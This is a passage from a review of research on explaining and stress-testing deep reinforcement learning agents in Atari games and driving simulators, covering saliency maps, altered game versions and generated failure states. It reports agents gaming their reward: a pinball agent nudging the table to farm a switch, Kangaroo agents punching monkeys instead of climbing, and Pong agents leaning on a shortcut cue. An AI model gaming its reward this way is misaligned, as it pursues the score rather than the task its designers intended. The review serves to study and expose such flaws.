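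Lapuschkin and colleagues described the agent as better than human, citing DeepMind's published scores for DQN. That is a low standard in this game. A table in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reproduces the figures: 16,257 points for random play, 17,298 for the human tester and 42,684 for DQN. On the usual scale, where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, DQN gets 2,539%, mainly because the tester barely beat random play. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) argues that this baseline reflects beginner-level play and makes claims of superhuman play misleading. The human world record listed in *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) is 89,218,328 points.

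After long training, the agent's relevance maps concentrated on a few pixels around high-scoring switches, and the flippers no longer stood out. The researchers then examined the gameplay behind these maps and found the agent nudging the ball towards a switch at the top right, a short passage the ball can roll through. It sent the ball through exactly four times, which earns an extra ball. Then it nudged the ball to a similar passage at the top left and kept it bouncing back and forth there, scoring each time, without causing a tilt.

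The agent did not keep scoring like this throughout Lapuschkin and colleagues' own recording, although they wrote that it could do so "infinitely". In about 95 seconds of play, it spent roughly half the time at the left-hand switch before it made a mistake and the ball bounced away. It then had to regain control and start again.

The replay established the exploit. A saliency map cannot show nudging, because nudging is an action and not an object on the screen. The list of actions the agent chose would also show, without a map, whether it ever raised a flipper. According to the main text, the maps drew attention to the right stretches of play. But the appendix introduces the nudging first and then uses the maps to examine it more closely, so it is not quite certain whether the maps came before the discovery of the nudging.

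Lapuschkin and colleagues argued that the maps make such habits much easier to spot, since an observer would have to watch many games before concluding that the agent ignores the flippers. That may be true, but "ignores" has two meanings. The agent may never move the flippers, which is visible in its actions, or its choices may not depend on how the flippers look, which only a map or an edited screen could reveal. The maps also suggest that the agent uses on-screen icons to track its progress, which nobody could see in a video. While the agent was sending the ball through the right-hand switch, the maps highlighted the icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes. After the fourth pass, the highlight moved to the left-hand switch. The researchers concluded from this that the agent relies on the icons, which they could have checked by erasing one and seeing whether the agent changed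 sides at the wrong moment.

The researchers ran tests of this kind on an image classifier in the same study, but not on the pinball agent. The classifier's maps for photographs of horses highlighted a copyright tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it labelled the car a horse. Readers can at least check the pinball replay, because the published videos show the game together with its maps, according to the *Description of Supplementary Files*.

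### A doubt about the positive-only rule

The dark flippers need careful interpretation because Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) have since shown, in *When Explanations Lie*, that the positive-only rule produces almost the same map whatever the later layers of a network contain. Each backward step multiplies the relevance by a table of non-negative shares. Over many steps, this blends the starting values until every starting point leads to nearly the same pattern, differing only in overall strength.

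Sixt and colleagues measured this by starting the backward pass from pairs of random values and comparing the resulting maps. In a small image classifier with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, the median cosine similarity was above 0.999999, where 1 means an identical pattern. They did not test any game-playing agents, but the Atari network has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, so it may well have the same problem. If it does, the map for "nudge left" would look much like the map for "raise the left flipper", and dark flippers would mean only that the early layers respond weakly to them.

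*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that these maps barely change when the weights are randomised, but argues that they still do well in tests that cover parts of the image. If so, the pinball maps could be right about the flippers. Covering the flippers on the screen while the agent played would have shown whether the maps were right.

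### Ball, paddle and tunnel

For Breakout, Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks and saved each one 200 times, after every 100,000 updates. They let a fully trained network play, took 500 frames from early in its game and 500 from late in it, and made maps of these frames for every saved network. For each object they compared the average relevance of its pixels with the average over the whole frame:

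$$r = \frac{R_o / A_o}{R_f / A_f}$$

Here $R_o$ and $A_o$ are the object's relevance and area, and $R_f$ and $A_f$ are the frame's. An object that covers 0.5% of the frame and gets 2% of the relevance has an $r$ of 4. Dividing by area keeps a large object from looking important just because of its size.

The ball gained relevance first, before the networks could play even moderately well, and the paddle gained it a few saved networks later. The agents began to dig tunnels at the sides of the wall after about 40 of the 200 training periods. Relevance on the tunnel, defined as the cleared part of the leftmost and rightmost columns, rose until about the 80th period and then levelled off. The researchers took this as a sign of a new strategy.

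In a comparison of network designs, the relevance map of a network with only one fully connected layer soon highlighted the ball and the paddle, but never the tunnel. This network did not learn to dig tunnels, and it missed about one ball in four. The map therefore matched the behaviour both in agents that tunnel and in one that doesn't.

It is less clear that the networks respond to the tunnel itself. The tunnel is a black gap, and LRP can highlight it only because, in the lowest layer, it divides relevance among pixels without regard to brightness. Each filter there covers eight by eight pixels, so when a filter responds to the bricks beside a gap, some of its relevance goes to the gap. Plain gradient maps of the same six networks put no weight on the tunnel. Lapuschkin and colleagues preferred LRP because its maps were clearer, which is not evidence that they are more faithful. When Atrey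 and colleagues later moved the tunnel in games played by another agent, the highlight in their maps did not reliably follow it.

With a replay buffer of five million steps, relevance moved to the tunnel later but more abruptly than with 50,000 steps, and ended up more concentrated there. Beylier and colleagues found that larger buffers shifted credit to the bricks and left DQN agents more fragile. More relevance near the wall can therefore accompany a good strategy, a fragile one, or both.

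### A paddle stuck at the edge

Watching the Breakout agent play revealed its clearest weakness. Late in a game, if the agent loses the ball while the paddle is far from the centre, it may never launch the next one. In the published example, the agent moves right to reach a falling ball, misses it, and chooses "right" again with the paddle already half hidden at the edge of the screen. The paddle can't go any further, so the screen doesn't change. The network always outputs the same action when it gets the same four frames, so play stops at step 764.

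In ordinary runs the agent made a random move 10% of the time, and eventually one of these moves would restart play. The fault therefore hardly affected the score, and the researchers exposed it by turning the random moves off. They also used the maps to measure relevance on the paddle, which peaks about ten steps before the deadlock and almost vanishes once the ball has gone. This measurement does not explain why the agent gets stuck. The researchers' explanation was that the agent had learned to press "fire" at the start of a game but did not do so in the later stages, because it had seen too few nearly cleared walls in training. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training an agent on more late-game positions.

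### Sorting hundreds of maps into groups

Reading maps one at a time takes too long for a large collection, so the team developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups. The software makes a map for every image or frame, shrinks it to a coarse grid and links it to the maps most similar to it. It then counts the groups in this network of links using the matrix

$$L = D - W$$

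where $W$ holds the strength of the link between each pair of maps, and $D$ holds each map's total on its diagonal. The number of eigenvalues of $L$ that equal zero is the number of completely separate groups.

Suppose there are four maps, with A linked to B and C linked to D, each link with strength 1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to two groups. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between B and C changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. The large jump after the second value still indicates two groups. Real data rarely separate cleanly, so the analyst looks for a jump like this one and then inspects the maps in each group.

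On photographs, the method showed that a neural network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the plain strips added at the top and bottom to make the picture square. The researchers had missed this when they went through the maps by hand. Changing the strips changed the network's output, which confirmed the finding. Some of the same researchers later applied the method to a much larger photo collection in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (Anders, Marinč and colleagues, 2019).

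The game results were more modest. The researchers recorded one session of about 95 seconds for each game, which gave 931 maps for Breakout and 941 for pinball. The Breakout maps formed two or three groups, including one from early play, when the wall was mostly intact, and one from the end, when the ball was bouncing above the bricks. The pinball maps formed three groups. One came from the right-hand switch and two from the left-hand switch, with the ball either high or low. These last two belong to a single strategy, so a separate group of maps does not always mean a separate strategy.

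Grouping the maps gave tidier clusters than grouping the screens, which split into many small ones. But the researchers already knew these phases from watching the games, and SpRAy revealed no new habit in either agent.

### Whether nudging counts as a flaw

The researchers described the pinball strategy in different ways. In the published article, Lapuschkin and colleagues listed it as "a game loophole" among undesired behaviours. The Bernstein Network press release *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) instead presented the pinball and Breakout agents' strategies as unexpectedly "smart". In it, Wojciech Samek, one of the researchers, said the systems had clearly "understood" the games, which is hard to reconcile with a Breakout agent that can't launch a new ball.

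The agent played within the rules of Video Pinball. Atari states the goal as keeping the ball in play and scoring as many points as possible, and it lists nudging among the normal controls. Nudging is also not a shortcut in the sense of a misleading cue, because the behaviour itself earns the points the agent was trained to earn.

The nudging becomes a flaw if the agent was supposed to learn something else, such as playing with the flippers or coping with a real table, which would tilt after a few strong shoves. Lapuschkin and colleagues predicted that the agent would do well only until someone updated the game to prevent excessive nudging. They did not test this, and nobody else can test it on the same agent without the weights. Google's Dopamine release probably includes DQN pinball agents. If they also nudge the table, the prediction could be tested on them with a stricter tilt limit.

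## Pong and other Atari agents that fail on easier versions of their games

Pong agents that easily beat the built-in opponent failed on a modified version of the game, a test the pinball agent never faced. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that these agents use the opponent's paddle to decide where to put their own. When the researchers made that paddle invisible, the agents played about as badly as a random policy.

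### A paddle that follows the ball

Pong moves the opponent's paddle towards the height of the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded both heights every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent can therefore work out the ball's height from either object and earn the same reward. The paddle may be the easier cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

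The researchers discovered this by reading a decision tree, not a saliency map. They had trained an agent that chooses its moves through a series of simple comparisons, and in Pong it compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. That agent received a list of objects instead of an image, so the researchers also tested pixel-based agents, which might have behaved differently, on two altered versions of the game. In NoEnemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stands still after hitting the ball until the agent returns it.

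They trained the pixel-based agents themselves for 20 million frames, using PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They published their code but listed no weights for these agents. In normal Pong, where the first side to reach 21 points wins, the agents won by an average of 16.4 points. In NoEnemy they fell to the level of random play, and DQN agents did about as badly.

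LazyEnemy is a better test than hiding the opponent's paddle, which removes a cue but also creates a screen the agents have never seen. In LazyEnemy, all three objects stay visible and only the link between paddle and ball changes. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained another set of PPO agents, whose average result fell from 16.0 in normal Pong to −12.6 in LazyEnemy. That is still better than random play, which scores about −20, and means the agents won roughly eight points per game. The lazy opponent is easier to beat, which may account for some of those points, but the agents probably don't ignore the ball completely. Hiding the ball and leaving the opponent visible would show how much they depend on the ball.

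### Why the saliency map looked reassuring

Saliency maps for the PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer could easily conclude that the agents track the ball and aim past the opponent.

Two invented policies show why such a map can't answer this question. The first moves its paddle to the height $0.7e + 0.3b$, where $e$ is the height of the opponent's paddle and $b$ is the height of the ball. In ordinary play, $e$ might be 147 and $b$ 150, so the paddle moves to about 148 and, being 16 pixels tall, hits the ball. The second policy moves its paddle to the ball's height and shifts it by a few pixels depending on where the opponent is, so that the ball bounces off the paddle's edge at a steep angle. Each policy reacts to the ball and both paddles, so a saliency map could mark all three in either case.

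If the opponent freezes at height 60 and the ball arrives at 150, the first policy moves its paddle to 87 and misses, but the second still returns the ball. Comparing how bright each object is on the map wouldn't reliably distinguish the two policies either, because even a small shift in the target can change the agent's next move.

Greydanus and colleagues had also suspected that their Pong agent depended on its particular opponent, but they thought it had learned a fixed series of moves. That explanation doesn't fit the newer agents, whose version of Pong randomly repeats the previous action 25% of the time. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle should cope with a new opponent that tracks the ball, while an agent that has memorised its moves should fail as soon as the opponent's timing changes.

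### Rewriting the console's memory

Toybox replaces the original games with copies, but HackAtari runs the original program and overwrites parts of the console's memory during play. A downloaded policy can therefore play the altered game without retraining. The first version of HackAtari offered 50 variations of 16 games.

In Freeway, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Giving the cells that control the cars' movement the same value makes the cars drive side by side. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50. Delfosse and colleagues had to change cell 21, because the game overwrites any change to cell 50 at the next step. To make the opponent lazy, their software compares the ball's last two positions to work out which way it is moving. While the ball is moving towards the agent, the software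 keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to the height at which the opponent hit the ball.

### Public agents on altered games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, the same group tested six kinds of pixel-based agent on variations of 17 games. Most were released policies. The DQN, C51 and M-DQN agents came from a public collection by Florin Gogianu and colleagues, which appears to be the Bitdefender release, and the i-DQN and IMPALA agents came from Hugging Face (M-DQN and i-DQN are newer variants of DQN). The group trained the PPO agents itself and promised to release them once a journal or conference accepted the paper.

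The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results:

| Game | DQN | C51 | M-DQN | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, original | 19 | 5 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 9 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | −15 | −13 | −16 | −18 | −15 | 6 |
| Freeway, original | 27 | 32 | 34 | 33 | 31 | 33 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 35 |
| Boxing, original | 92 | 77 | 95 | 96 | 99 | 94 |
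| Boxing, player in red | −2 | −7 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Breakout, original | 123 | 41 | 284 | 259 | 391 | 303 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 144 | 23 | 261 | 103 | 413 | 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 4 | 2 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 76 |

To compare games with different scoring, the researchers calculated a performance change:

$$PC = \frac{(M_{new} - R_{new}) - (M_{old} - R_{old})}{|M_{old} - R_{old}|}$$

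$M$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the score of random play, each measured in the new and old versions of the game. If random play scores about −20 in both versions of Pong, PPO drops from 38 points above random to 5, a change of −87%, while IMPALA drops from 29 to 26, a change of −10%.

The IMPALA agents are an exception to the general pattern. They coped with the lazy opponent and crossed the road between stopped cars, while most of the other agents never got across. The type of network does not explain this, because the PPO agents also used IMPALA-style convolutional layers. The researchers had to run the IMPALA agents with a different software package, so it would be worth checking that the altered games behaved the same way there. The IMPALA agents still failed when the boxer changed colour, so they too depended on some details of the original game.

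The results also depend on what changes in the game. When the stopped cars in Freeway stood at the edge of the road, PPO's score rose from 31 to 39 and M-DQN's from 34 to 40. In StarGunner, a shooting game, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when the flying enemies stood still. Some other variations, such as a new maze in Ms Pacman or two police cars in Bank Heist, are not obviously simplifications.

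### People on the same variations

When an agent trains on one fixed version of Pong, its reward does not distinguish between relying on the ball and relying on the opponent's paddle, so the agent can learn to use the wrong cue. The network and the algorithm can learn to play without this shortcut. When Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on LazyEnemy from the start, it won by an average of 18.1 points.

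Their answer to the objection is that people also practised only on the original games, yet usually did as well or better on the variations. They tested at least three people per game:

| Variation | PPO, original | PPO, altered | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars side by side | 31.4 | 20.4 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
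| Ms Pacman, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 640 | 726 |
| Boxing, one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

The Pong result is less convincing than the Ms Pacman result. People lost heavily in both versions of Pong, and their score in LazyEnemy was almost the same as the agents'. The agents lost an ability that these players never had, so it is hard to say how a strong human player would have reacted. In Ms Pacman, people scored well above the agents in the original maze and did not get worse in a new one, although their scores varied widely.

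The later study extended the comparison to one variation in each of 15 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* argues that people's ability to handle simpler versions suggests they learn the task and not just the particular game. But people already know what balls, roads and enemies are, while the agents start from random weights. The comparison therefore shows that people and agents differ in what they can do after practising the same game, but not that the agents learned badly from the information they had.

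The fairness of the test matters less to an auditor, because someone who downloads a Pong agent needs to know that it may stop returning the ball if the opponent behaves differently. Ordinary scores will not reveal this.

### Policies that use named objects

The discovery came from Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, which divide a policy into stages that a person can inspect. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours, which Delfosse and colleagues read from the console's memory. The second stage calculates relations such as distance and speed, using functions chosen by people. A small network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and an algorithm called VIPER then converts the network into a decision tree, so a person can follow the comparisons that led to any move.

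To remove the Pong shortcut, the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent again. It won normal Pong by an average of 17.5 points, about the same as the 17.2 before the deletion. The new agent also played well in NoEnemy. This is partly by design, because an agent that never receives the opponent's position cannot be affected when the opponent becomes invisible. The result is more useful as evidence that an agent can win without knowing where its opponent is.

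Removing inputs sometimes hurt performance. In Boxing, the average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0 when the researchers pruned the inputs they considered unnecessary. The method also requires someone to decide which objects matter and a reliable way to find them. An alternative that worked in Pong was to give the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball. Agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent, even though the opponent was still in their input.

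Giving an agent objects instead of pixels does not by itself prevent it from failing on an easier version of the game. In the later tests, an agent that received a list of object positions won normal Pong by 19 points but lost to the lazy opponent by 20. An agent that received a separate simplified image for each type of object won both versions, by 19 and 17 points respectively. A SCoBots agent won them by 16 and 17, as one would expect if its makers had removed the opponent from its inputs.

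Object-based inputs helped more consistently with changes in colour. An agent whose input showed every object as a plain white shape kept its Boxing score of 96 when the player turned red, and its Breakout score hardly changed when the paddle and ball changed colour. But in ordinary Breakout it scored 259, compared with 391 for the pixel-based PPO agent, and SCoBots scored 21. The white-shape agent had trained for 40 million frames and the pixel-based agent for 200 million, which may explain some of the gap between them.

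### Kangaroo agents that never climb

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, and she can earn points by punching monkeys on the way. Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, trained PPO, DQN and C51 agents that scored about 14,000 points or more by staying in a corner of the bottom floor and punching monkeys. None reached the second floor in 30 test runs per algorithm. The researchers could see this from the agents' behaviour without a saliency map. They listed no public weights for these agents.

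To get agents to climb, Ye and colleagues wrote logical rules that select among separately trained skills, such as climbing a ladder. PPO learned alongside this rule-based controller, while DQN and C51 learned from games it had played:

| Agent | Average score | Reached floor 2 | Reached floor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 14,592 | 0% | 0% |
| DQN | 14,822 | 0% | 0% |
| C51 | 13,854 | 0% | 0% |
| PPO combined with the rules | 5,351 | 100% | 50% |
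| DQN pretrained with the rules | 114,665 | 100% | 100% |
| C51 pretrained with the rules | 8,193 | 100% | 100% |

The C51 results show that the score is a poor measure of the intended task. The version that always reached the fourth floor scored much lower than the version that never left the first.

Delfosse and colleagues had blamed the reward in Kangaroo, because punching monkeys earns more points in total than climbing to the joey. When they added a reward for moving towards the joey, their SCoBots completed the level. But the pretrained DQN agent scored nearly eight times as many points as the ordinary one, so climbing can earn far more than punching once an agent learns to do it well. The ordinary agents seem to have settled on an easy source of points before finding a better one. Unlike the Pong agents, they were not relying on a misleading visual cue.

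HackAtari's safe version of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and falling coconuts. PPO agents trained on the original game scored zero on it, while people improved from 2,344 to 12,200. However, PPO also scored zero when Delfosse and colleagues trained it on the safe version from the start. With no monkeys to punch, the remaining points were probably too far away for the agent to discover by trial and error. The zero scored by agents trained on the original game therefore does not show that they failed to transfer a skill, since they may never have learned to climb.

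Pretraining with rules did not help in every game. In Seaquest, it lowered the average scores of all three algorithms, and DQN's fell from 3,259 to 1,966. Ye and colleagues suggested that their rules or the separately trained skills might have been poorly designed for that game.

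## Generated game states that expose an agent's weaknesses

Delfosse and colleagues had to think of each change to Pong or Freeway before they could test it. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) automated the search for revealing situations in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling its training data, on frames from an agent's play. An optimiser then searched the images this model can generate for states that the agent rates as very good, very bad or critical. They tried the method on 50 Atari games and a driving simulator.

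### Learning to draw game frames

The generative model is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder $f$ compresses a frame $s$ into a small region of a space with 100 dimensions, and its decoder $g$ turns a point in that region back into a frame $\hat{s}$. Rupprecht and colleagues trained it on 10,000 frames, which took about four hours on one graphics card. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}_p(s) + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_a(s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(s),\ \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

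The term $\mathcal{L}_p$ compares the pixels of $\hat{s}$ with those of $s$ and gives more weight to pixels that a saliency map marks as important. Without this weighting, the model tends to leave out the ball in Pong, because a few wrong pixels out of 7,056 barely increase the error. The map comes from guided backpropagation, which resembled an edge detector in tests on image classifiers. Rupprecht and colleagues knew that gradient maps may explain a network badly, and used this one only to decide which details the model should reproduce most accurately. An edge detector might be good enough for that, but the model can still blur an object that the map misses.

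The second term is $\mathcal{L}_a = \lVert A(s) - A(\hat{s}) \rVert^2$, where $A$ is the agent's output, such as its list of Q-values. It penalises reconstructions that change the agent's output. The KL term keeps the encoder's regions close to a standard normal distribution, so a search can start from a random point and still produce a plausible frame.

### Searching for good, bad and critical states

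During the search, the agent and the generative model stay fixed. The optimiser changes only the position in the compressed space, with a penalty for moving far from where the training frames lie. The user chooses the search target, and the simplest is the agent's output for one action. For example, the search can look for states where the output for braking is highest.

In a bad state, even the best action has a low Q-value. Rupprecht and colleagues measure this with a soft maximum of the Q-values $q_1, \dots, q_m$:

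$$T^-(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

This is a weighted average in which high Q-values count most, and a larger $\beta$ brings it closer to the true maximum. The soft version changes smoothly when a different action becomes the best one, which helps the optimiser. The soft minimum is $T^+(q) = -T^-(-q)$, and the gap between the two is $T^\pm = T^- - T^+$. Three invented states with three actions each, and $\beta = 2$, show what the measures pick out:

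| State | Q-values | Soft maximum | Soft minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5, 5, 4 | 4.94 | 4.21 | 0.72 |
| Critical | 5, 1, 0 | 5.00 | 0.12 | 4.88 |
| Hopeless | 1, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Lowering the soft maximum leads to the hopeless state, where no action helps. Raising the soft minimum leads to the safe state, and widening the gap between the two leads to the critical state, where the choice of action matters most. The published text describes only minimisation, so anyone reimplementing the method has to reverse the sign for the soft minimum and the gap.

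All these searches use the agent's own estimates. If an agent does not recognise a danger, it may give a deadly state high Q-values, and the search for bad states will miss it. A person then has to notice the error, either because a dangerous scene appears among the good states or because an expected danger is missing from the bad ones.

### Submarines without oxygen

Rupprecht and colleagues found a weakness in a Seaquest agent by searching for states that maximise the Q-value of each action in turn. They had trained the agent themselves for two million steps with double DQN, a variant of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate Q-values. Many of the resulting images showed a low or nearly empty oxygen gauge. The submarine has to go up in such a state, but low gauges also appeared in the images for every other action. The researchers concluded that the agent had not learned the importance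 of surfacing. They then watched several games and found that it died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions.

The replays confirm the weakness, though the researchers gave no count of deaths. The images are weaker evidence that the agent ignores the gauge. The image model was trained on play by an agent that kept running out of air, so low gauges may be common in its images even without a search. The researchers did not report how common they were. A direct test would have been to refill the gauge in real frames and check whether the Q-value of "up" falls. The training settings may also have contributed to the weakness. With a discount factor of 0.95, points earned 60 decisions after surfacing count for only about 5% of their value.

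Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found the flaw by looking through the 10,000 training frames, but argued that a handful of generated images is much quicker to review. Ordinary gameplay videos can also be quick to review, and Such and colleagues found nine other Seaquest agents with the same habit by watching them play.

The team also examined a Seaquest policy trained with ACKTR, an actor-critic method, and released in Ilya Kostrikov's public code repository. A search for critical states again produced low oxygen gauges and nearby enemies, but this time the researchers interpreted the low gauge as a choice between surviving and suffocating. The same feature therefore suggested that this agent was aware of its oxygen supply and that the earlier one was not. Both interpretations could be right, since the searches had different targets, but the researchers described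 no replays of the ACKTR agent. The images show that the method works on a downloaded policy, but they do not establish that the policy has a weakness.

### Careful and distracted pedestrians

Rupprecht and colleagues built their own driving simulator and trained agents in it with A2C. One agent learned in a city where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. The researchers generated 16 states that this agent rated as bad. These contained other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected the agent had not learned how serious such a collision would be.

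They tested this by moving the same agent to a city where people looked at their phones and walked into the road without checking for cars. The agent ran them over, which independently confirmed the suspicion raised by the pictures.

The missing collisions have another possible explanation. If the generative model was trained only on frames from the careful city, it probably had no examples of a person stepping in front of the car, and may have been unable to draw that scene however the agent would have rated it. The pictures would then reveal a gap in the training data that the agent and the model share. That is useful to an auditor, but a list of the situations in the training data would reveal it too. The researchers designed both cities to test whether their method could expose this kind of problem, so they knew what to look for, as in the hint-pixel experiment. They did not report how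 often the agent hit people, or how an agent trained among distracted pedestrians would have performed.

When the researchers searched for states in which a second driving agent would brake, one of three randomly chosen images showed an empty road. They called this unnecessary braking, but that finding remains untested. The agent may instead have reacted to a faint trace of a car or person that a viewer would miss. Driving it along empty roads in the simulator would have shown whether it brakes unnecessarily.

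### Playing on reconstructed frames

To check whether the generative model keeps what the agent needs, Rupprecht and colleagues let agents play while seeing only reconstructed frames. The scores are averages over 20 games:

| What the agent saw | Pong | Q*bert | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 64 | 108 |
| Frames from the full method | 14 | 31 | 109 |
| Frames from a model with saliency-weighted pixels only | 4 | 28 | 98 |
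| Frames from an ordinary autoencoder | −8 | 26 | 95 |

In Pong, the full method's reconstructions preserve everything the agent needs to reach its usual score. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, the agent loses half its score, so the reconstructions must omit or distort something important. If this agent gives a generated Q*bert state a low value, the cause may be a badly drawn cube rather than the situation. An auditor would have to recreate the state in the real game before concluding that the agent has a weakness.

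Even a perfect reconstruction score leaves some doubt about what the pictures mean, because the term $\mathcal{L}_a$ rewards any pixels that make the agent respond as it did to the original, including faint patterns that mean nothing to a person. The optimiser also moves away from the frames used to test the reconstructions. Rupprecht and colleagues gave no reconstruction scores for Seaquest or the driving simulator, so confidence in their two main findings depends on the replays and the distracted pedestrians.

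They also checked whether the model was only copying its training data. For the driving simulator, they compared each generated state with the most similar training frame and counted a pixel as different if a colour value had changed by at least 25%. On average, a quarter of the pixels differed, and 73% of the states differed in more than a fifth of their pixels, which rules out simple copying. But blurring a building also changes its pixels, so the figures do not measure how many of the situations were new.

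Optimising the image directly, without a generative model, failed. Rupprecht and colleagues tried to keep the images realistic by blurring, shifting, rotating and cropping them during the search, but the results looked nothing like the games. Such and colleagues had the same problem with DQN's Q-values. The newer images look realistic because of the generative model, so their realism is little evidence about the agent. For example, the method produced reasonable pictures of Montezuma's Revenge even though the DQN agent had not learned to play it.

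### The smallest change that alters a move

A generated state can also answer a question about one particular decision. A counterfactual state is a slightly altered version of a real frame in which the agent would choose a different action. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained their own A3C agents and a model that draws a frame from two inputs, a description of the scene with the information about the agent's choice removed, and a list of action probabilities. To find a suitable list, they adjust a compressed copy $z$ of the agent's internal activations by minimising

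$$\lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(z, a')\big)$$

where $z_0$ is the starting point and $\pi(z, a')$ is the probability of the desired action $a'$. The first part keeps the change small, and the second makes $a'$ more likely.

In one Seaquest example, the model added an enemy on the left, and the agent's new action was to turn the submarine around and fire. In another, the model drew two submarines, which never happens in the game. Olson and colleagues also trained a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. The ship did not move in any of this agent's counterfactual states, which fits the planted flaw. The team separately studied whether volunteers could find such a flaw from the pictures.

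An altered frame can be tested by showing it to the agent and seeing whether the agent chooses $a'$. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, did this for three Ms Pacman agents they had trained with different rewards and for the two Space Invaders agents from Olson and colleagues. With the older method, only 17% to 28% of the images produced the intended action, not far above what a random choice among five or six actions would give. Their own method sorts frames by the action the agent chose and learns to translate an image from one group to another, as other software turns photographs of horses into zebras. It reached 46% to 70%, so 30% to 54% of its images still illustrate a decision the agent would not make. Saulières shows a Ms Pacman example meant to explain a move to the left, but Ms Pacman is missing from the image.

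Huber and colleagues generate one frame and show it to the agent four times, so nothing on the screen appears to move. *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) generates all four frames and uses a saliency map to restrict where it changes them. For agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C, the success rate was 94% to 100% in Pong and at least 99% on a simulated highway, but only 39% to 43% in Ms Pacman. A drawback of the restriction is that it discourages changes to anything the map does not highlight.

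High success rates can also mislead. When Samadi and colleagues applied the method of Olson and colleagues to their DQN and PPO agents for Space Invaders and Ms Pacman, every generated image produced the intended action. But the method kept generating the same scenes instead of making small changes to the original frame. Such an image shows that the agent sometimes moves left, but doesn't explain why it moved right in the original frame.

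In *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) used a search closer to that of Rupprecht and colleagues. Their autoencoder learns to reconstruct both the observation and measures of how the agent behaves, and they search its compressed space for a different outcome. In three environments, this gave better counterfactuals than an autoencoder trained on observations alone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes counterfactual methods as still limited to simple environments such as grid worlds and Atari, although the highway agents are a partial exception.

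### Checking generated failures in the simulator

Recent work on testing mostly avoids impossible images by searching over starting conditions, such as a road layout or a robot's initial pose, and letting the simulator generate the states that follow. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) argues that rewards give such a search little guidance when an agent is already good. In Cart Pole, for example, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, every successful run earns the same reward. The paper's method first tests settings a person would expect to be hard, such as a high initial speed, then spreads later tests evenly over the remaining possibilities. It needed less than half as much testing as random search.

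A generative model does not always find more failures than chance. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* gave each method 12 hours per task and counted a failure only if a second, stronger policy succeeded from the same starting point. This rule excludes situations that no agent could handle, a check that would also suit generated game states. One of the methods used a diffusion model, which creates new examples by gradually removing noise:

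| Task | Failures found by random testing | Failures found by the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 5,731 (0.91% of tests) | 1,210 (0.49%) |
| Two-legged walking | 8,026 (1.81%) | 1,050 (1.04%) |
| City driving | 157 (6.61%) | 188 (7.92%) |

The diffusion model was slower on the two simpler tasks, and each of its tests was less likely to reveal a failure. It had a small advantage only in city driving, where each run takes longer and the tested agent was Roach, a publicly available pretrained policy.

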